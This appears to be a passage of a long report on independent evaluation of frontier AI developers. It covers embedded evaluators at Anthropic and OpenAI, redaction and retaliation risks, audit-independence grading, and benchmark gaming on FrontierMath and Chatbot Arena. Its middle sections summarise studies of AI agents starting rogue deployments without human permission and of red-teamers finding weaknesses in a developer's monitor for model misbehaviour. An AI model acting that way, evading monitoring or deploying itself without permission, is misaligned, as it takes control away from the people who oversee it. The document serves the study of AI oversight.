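The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Plant operators must give them rent-free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, and it can fine an operator or order it to shut down a reactor.

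The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest ones. By law, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Most of what they find is confidential, and they protect the public mainly by making banks change what they do.

Embedded AI evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners and depend on agreements with the developer. They cannot compel an answer, impose a fine or stop a training run, and the developer can decline to renew the arrangement. If the developer ignores their advice, they can do little except publish it. Control over publication therefore matters more to them than to bank examiners, who can enforce their findings in other ways.

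### The September pledges and the open letter

In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September with a similar pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also made commitments on outside evaluation under a White House accord.

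Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, whose organisations were candidates for the work. They set out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
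2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
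4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Companies may make exceptions for data that belong to customers and other third parties.

None of these conditions would require a company to act on its evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. If an evaluator refuted a claim on which the company had based a decision, outsiders could at least ask why the company had not reversed it.

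OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for a company to fix problems before an evaluator publishes its findings. A delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that attackers could exploit. Without a fixed limit, though, a company could keep postponing an embarrassing report until it was out of date.

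### The first five arrangements

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the main terms, with dashes marking gaps. The payment entries for METR and Apollo are their general policies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
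|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and staff | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Specialists in the inner workings of models | Two planned assessments | Six weeks from early December, with OpenAI approving each person |
| Systems seen | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Models' inner workings | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
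| Contact with employees | Direct, by Anthropic's description of embedding | Pre-approved employees, with OpenAI involved if others get in touch | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | — | Works on site, with a named contact |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Usually market rates, never dependent on findings | — | None | None, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
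| Redaction and results that cannot be published | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto conclusions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, and Apollo cannot publish unconfirmed statements by employees | Goodfire will publish some findings | — | OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Appeals | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's executives and a committee of its foundation's board |

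METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the access requested in the open letter. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

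Goodfire's work is the hardest to call independent. The company will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but its investors might not want a harsh report to put off a possible buyer. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is better described as "second-party" than "third-party".

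METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrow, covering a training run that OpenAI chose, but METR will set its own priorities within it, including a search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor its models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful safeguard in case the assessment's scope proves too small. Transluce can ask for more access during the work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI's right to approve the staff is more worrying. It can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns are legitimate, but a company could also use such a right to keep out its most persistent critics.

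### From draft to publication

An evaluator can have full control over its conclusions and still lose control of the evidence for them. The agreements with OpenAI show where this can happen:

1. The evaluators gather evidence and write a draft, leaving out anything their agreement prohibits them from publishing.
2. They send the draft to the company. OpenAI has the right to see Transluce's report before its release.
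3. The company asks for redactions. In Apollo's case it can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
4. The two sides try to settle any disagreement. Transluce first takes a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.
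5. The evaluators check whether their conclusions still make sense without the missing evidence, and explain any important effect of the redactions.
6. They publish the report. Transluce also gives the committee a complete, unredacted version.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of dangerous actions. The company might be unable to change that conclusion but could redact the number of tests, the examples and a description of the monitor. Readers would then be unable to judge the worrying figure, and the company could say publicly that the evaluator had presented little evidence.

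This tactic is less useful when the evaluator has the right to say that a redaction affected a conclusion. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but not whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's interpretation without making any of the evidence public.

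Apollo's agreement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, has an extra rule about conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish information from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and report it if it found one. Without access to those records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

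There are good reasons for a rule of this kind. Employees can be mistaken, and a company should have a chance to correct rumours. But a request for confirmation may reveal who talked, since perhaps only three engineers knew about the monitor. Apollo would then have to choose between protecting its source and publishing what it had learned. It would be safer if the board's committee handled these requests, rather than the managers responsible for the monitor.

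Transluce faces a broader restriction. It can publish results only about released models, though it will also examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. Some of the worst dangers may arise from internal use, as Apollo argues, so the public could miss the findings that make embedding most valuable. The committee will still receive them and could press OpenAI to act, but readers of the public report might never learn of a problem, even if no one acted on it.

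### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was an earlier attempt to combine inside information with editorial independence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about the industry.

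In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become more robust in the coming months. The conclusion was unflattering to the companies, which had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response.

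METR described the weaknesses of this process. Until a company had approved the release of any of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. There is no sign that any company did withdraw. But the option to withdraw silently could distort the results even if METR reported honestly. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and half of those 20 withdraw when they see their private reports. Only ten of the remaining 90, or 11%, would have a serious problem, and readers would not know that ten others had withdrawn. A company could also use the threat of withdrawing to bargain over what METR disclosed.

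Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details were removed without any note. The redaction statement at the top of the report is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on METR's judgement of what was important.

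METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

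Any careful writer leaves out weak, irrelevant claims, but METR may have held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, the kind of bias Gilovich described. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account shows that they were wrong. Avoiding comparisons probably helped METR recruit four rival companies, but it also made the report less useful to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first.

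Terms did not improve steadily after this report. A month later, METR needed approval from OpenAI's staff for its text on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The reviewers had begun work before the new arrangement, saw only the company's internal risk report, and expected different terms in future.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Transluce, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's programme, wrote in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo, another evaluator in the programme, said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

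Outside critics have focused on evaluators' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators could read Slack, the messaging service staff use. Staff messages may show who objected to a decision and what worried them, whereas formal documents usually record the decision itself.

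The dispute sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests did not provoke such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. With access to one part of training, Apollo might be able to examine the first claim but would learn little about what models had done in internal use. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

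OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's November announcement had promised Apollo access to selected models and saved versions from training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems, as well as conversations with researchers, but only for the first of two stages. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what belongs in which stage. Apollo can settle some of it by publishing what access it requested and what it received. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

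Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it had chosen for their importance to key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators. The company said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

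Caution about security is reasonable. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier this year and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to several frontier developers would be an attractive target. Security could justify making evaluators work on OpenAI's devices, but it is a weaker reason to restrict their conversations with OpenAI's employees, who already know the secrets.

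The critics are right that the programme does not yet provide what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he is glad that OpenAI started it voluntarily and thinks it plausibly meets the commitments in the White House accord. OpenAI can fairly describe six weeks with a few models as a first step, but not as employee-like access.

### Retaliation against evaluators and their sources

A developer can punish an evaluator without suing it, for example by approving only its more agreeable staff next time. Funding from other sources gives partial protection. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing any one developer's cooperation, but the money would not restore its access. A fixed-term contract that the developer could end early only for a serious security breach would protect an evaluator better.

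Employees who talk to evaluators can lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR, and the dismissals are disputed. OpenAI may have been enforcing a rule, which most companies have, against sharing secrets without permission, or it may have been punishing the researchers for telling an evaluator about a safety problem, the kind of frankness that embedding depends on. The accusation alone is not enough to establish which happened, and both could be partly true.

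In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a safety document for comment, after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to its board criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is more accurate without seeing the document or OpenAI's personnel records.

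The law protects some employees who report dangers, but not necessarily those who report them to a private evaluator. American nuclear operators may not dismiss workers for taking safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people within the company, but METR belongs to neither group. Developers could close this gap in their contracts by promising not to punish anyone who answers an embedded evaluator's questions in good faith. The evaluator would still have to keep the company's secrets, so the promise need not allow employees to send documents to anyone else.

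### What closeness adds and what it may cost

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn from inside a developer. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research but had not yet made it twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism it could not have made from the public report alone.

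Short visits can also be productive. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its models. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. Three weeks is probably too short for visitors to become very attached to their hosts, although these organisations already knew each other well.

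Inspectors who work inside a company can also become less detached from it, even when they have legal powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. Beim found that its staff were too deferential to the banks, and one person told him they had seen this capture set in within three weeks on the job. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later said she was dismissed in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

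Constant presence also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. NRC inspectors had been based at the plant for years.

Regulators have tried to limit these dangers without withdrawing their inspectors. The NRC moves resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave their agency. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessment also include cooling-off periods. Rotation is harder in AI evaluation, where qualified people are scarce.

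Embedding evaluators inside the developer is probably worth the risk to their detachment, because outsiders cannot see most of what happens during training and internal use. Evaluators can reduce that risk by having different people collect the evidence and make the final judgement. METR's six people at Anthropic could gather and explain the records, and colleagues who had never worked there could draw the conclusions. Those colleagues would need access to confidential evidence under the agreement, which Anthropic might resist because each extra reader increases the risk of a leak.

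## Choosing tests and avoiding shared blind spots

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer, sees everything its employees see and publishes freely can still depend on the developer's method. Suppose the vendor of the CV-scoring model asks an unpaid evaluator whether the model gives men and women equal scores, and supplies 10,000 CVs for the test. The evaluator may correctly report that it does. But the vendor didn't ask about career gaps, and if all 10,000 CVs came from people with continuous employment, the evaluator could not have discovered a problem with how the model scores those gaps, even by accident.

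Developers can influence an evaluator's method by supplying the question, the test data or the software that runs the test. They may also supply the threat model, an account of how harm could occur, and evaluators who adopt it will probably not test for dangers it omits. If evaluators use the developer's threshold, the developer decides which results count as worrying. If a developer writes a long argument that its model is safe, a reviewer who works through it claim by claim may never ask what is missing. Developers can have these effects without acting in bad faith, and their own tests are often a sensible place to start.

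### Checking an argument, repeating a test and designing a new one

Evaluators who review a developer's argument check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but they usually have to take much of that evidence as given. If they repeat the developer's tests, they can check whether the results were accurate, but they will also repeat any mistake in the choice of test. Evaluators are most independent when they design their own assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, METR chose the question of rogue deployments and put it to four rival companies.

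A test designed by outsiders is not necessarily better than the developer's own. Outsiders may misunderstand the system, and METR could not get a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol from its own test.

In a post on kinds of third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts, such as by testing a model for dangerous abilities, from analysing evidence, such as by reviewing a developer's risk report. He thinks the two need different skills and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. He also suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts when the risks are greatest. If he is right, most reviewers will depend on evidence that developers collected.

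### METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and it treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

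According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, the survey questions, and details of its follow-up with participants. They also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. They began on 6 March, discussed the evidence with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and finished on 27 April.

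METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40%, which is far from a very low risk, would all have chosen that answer.

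The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Following up only the worrying answers introduces the same kind of bias as rechecking only the tests that a friend's model fails. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

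Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the threat model. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate AI progress without fully automating research, for example if it ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate it.

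METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field had emerged in the months since its release. Without such evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. This is a good reason for reviewers to have some evidence of their own, or at least some from another outside group. However, the evidence from months of public use came too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

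Anthropic had written that none of the survey's participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant problem in its original review. It removed this objection and a minor one from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR's main criticisms and overall conclusion did not change.

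In its summary, METR (2026) recommends that people read the original and promises another update if Anthropic's corrections materially affect METR's opinions. Publishing both versions was important because someone who saw only the second would not have known how Anthropic first presented its survey. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if nothing appeared.

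### Grading independence and shared errors

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes a protocol for grading the independence of audits that involve AI agents, whether auditors examine the agents or use them as tools. The protocol gives an audit three grades from 0 to 3, and the lowest becomes the overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI components the auditor shares with the audited system | Where the evidence comes from |
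|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model family, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation, with the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | Logs that the system cannot alter but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records, with an outside witness, that reveal later tampering |
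| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and it gets its data by a separate route | Records from secure hardware that also prevents the provider from inventing them |

Under this protocol, an audit could get a grade of 0 even if a regulator appointed the auditor, if the auditor used the audited company's model to read that model's account of itself. If a company will not disclose which components it uses, the audit can get at most 1 in the second column.

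Shared components matter because they can cause shared mistakes. Let *p*A be the probability that the first reviewer misses a fault, *p*B the probability that the second misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

*p*A·*p*B + ρ√(*p*A(1 − *p*A)*p*B(1 − *p*B))

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their errors are uncorrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, that adds 4.5 percentage points, so both miss 5.5%. Of the 100 faults the first reviewer misses out of 1,000, an uncorrelated second reviewer would find 90, but the correlated one would find only 45.

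A less accurate reviewer can therefore be more useful if its mistakes are different. A reviewer that missed 30% of faults, but whose misses were uncorrelated with the other reviewer's, would leave only 30 of the 1,000 undiscovered, compared with 55 for the more accurate but correlated reviewer. ρ is hard to estimate in practice because nobody knows about the faults that every reviewer missed. Researchers could plant faults in a system and count how many each team finds, as in the experiment with the hidden objective, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

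Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. If every pair of *n* reviewers has the same correlation ρ, their opinions are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, ten reviewers are worth about 1.8, and no number of reviewers is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes. An evaluator that uses several AI models to score answers should therefore not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. People and conventional software can share errors too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

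The protocol can expose weaknesses that a contract would not reveal, but its grades are rough. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate detection rates from values they assumed rather than from measurements of real audits. In their model, an internal team with separate AI components and the best evidence finds and reports at least 52% of the faults that the audited system missed, whatever the type of fault. An outside firm with a grade of 2 in every column has a higher overall grade but finds and reports only 46% in the worst case.

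The grades also don't show whether an audit addresses the right question. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, METR's objection to Anthropic's narrow threat model would not affect any of the three grades.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a test made up of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI paid for most of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to the solutions for all but a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems.

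Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 that December. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch accepted that it should have informed contributors more systematically, and promised to disclose sponsorship and access from the start of future projects.

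OpenAI could have benefited without training a model on the answers, by trying out different versions on the problems and keeping the changes that improved the score. Its competitors could not do this. Epoch withheld the solutions to the 50 problems as a safeguard. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the problems. A company with enough money could hire mathematicians to solve them.

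For Tier 4, a later set of even harder problems, Epoch withheld 20 of the 48 problems completely. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare how OpenAI's models did on the two groups:

| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
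| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The Tier 4 results give no sign that access raised OpenAI's scores, and the withheld problems may have been easier. The ten-percentage-point difference in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a sceptic would expect, but with only 53 withheld problems, it could easily be chance. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' on both the withheld problems and the rest. If the competitors' models also did ten points better on the problems that weren't withheld, those problems were probably easier. If only OpenAI's did, access would be a more likely explanation.

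OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini included two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. A comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The higher score could therefore have been accurate even if customers could not expect the same performance from the product.

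FrontierMath's web pages now disclose OpenAI's funding and access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score when the new version came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's funding evidently didn't guarantee it first place, but the result doesn't show whether access helped its models.

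Epoch has since introduced a test with no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains that the test's 68 problems were all unsolved when Epoch chose them, and that a computer program checks any proof a model produces. The main remaining risk is a mistake in translating a problem into the program's language. Google's researchers had already collected translations of 50 problems, and Epoch used AI to translate the other 18.

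### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns these votes into an influential ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers had privately tested many versions of their models, and only the version they chose to release received a public score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

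Singh and colleagues had an interest in the dispute because most of them worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. They began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. But they also ran a simple experiment that did not depend on anyone trusting them. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

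Arena (2025) replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. That is true, but a developer that can choose which version to release can benefit from chance. If those margins of about 20 points either way are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It rejected a simulation in the paper that suggested a gain of about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

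Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that private testing was open to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's initial response did not address the possibility that developers could test dozens of versions and publish only the best.

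New votes can correct a lucky score, but they cannot remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if voters want the same things as other users. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the subjects and formats popular on the site. For Llama 4, Meta submitted a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the downloadable version.

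Arena has since changed several rules. In May 2025, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes behind the ranking. By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) treated every score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the model received enough new votes.

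These changes deal fairly well with luck. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions and gives the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Without either measure, readers cannot tell how many attempts a developer made before producing a highly ranked model.

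### Which safeguards help

The academics who studied Meta's platforms registered their methods in advance, and other evaluators can do the same. Anthropic could have committed in advance to following up with either everyone who took its survey or a random sample of them, whatever their answers. Before seeing any votes, a developer testing models on Arena could name the version it intended to release. However, registering a method can commit evaluators to a bad test. Those looking for unfamiliar dangers need to improvise, so they should be free to add tests later, and they should say which ones they added.

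Like Forum AI's questions, most of FrontierMath's problems were secret, so outsiders could not find the mistakes in them. A good compromise is for evaluators to let a second group of experts inspect the questions confidentially, and to publish questions after replacing them. The developer should not see the withheld questions, because seeing them is an advantage even without the answers.

A second team is more likely to find shared blind spots by using a different method than by repeating the same tests. If it can do only one, the choice should depend on whether it has more reason to doubt the reported numbers or the tests themselves.

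Evaluators should also publish their disagreements, with the developer and among themselves. METR listed its objections to Anthropic's argument and rated how serious each one was, so readers could reject one objection without dismissing the rest. An evaluation team that reports only its majority opinion may omit the objection of the one member who noticed a mistake.

When people affected by a system help decide which harms to test for, the evaluator should record which of their suggestions it rejected and why. Otherwise the evaluator could consult them and then ignore everything they said.

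Standard methods let buyers compare products, make it easier for a second team to check the first, and stop developers from choosing the easiest test. But they can also give every evaluator the same blind spot. If a standard test cannot detect 4% of serious faults, a hundred financially independent evaluators who use only that test will all miss that 4%. Errors in the old version of FrontierMath similarly affected everyone who relied on its scores, no matter who paid them.

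This is a strong argument against using only standard tests, but not against having any. Evaluators could run a common set of tests and reserve perhaps a third of their time for questions and methods they choose themselves. They should report what they did on standard forms, which make results easier to compare without requiring everyone to look for the same faults. A regulator that appoints two evaluators should choose ones with different training and tools, and have them work separately until both have recorded their conclusions.

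## Audit duties in hiring software and online platforms

Outside auditors have examined hiring software since at least 2020. Vendors volunteered for the early audits, and New York City has required audits since 2023. The European Union also began requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms in 2023. Under both laws, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

### The pymetrics audit

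Pymetrics asks job applicants to play twelve short games based on psychological studies. A model then recommends the applicants who play most like the employer's best current staff. The company said that every model it released satisfied US regulators' four-fifths rule. Researchers at Northeastern University tested this claim in summer 2020.

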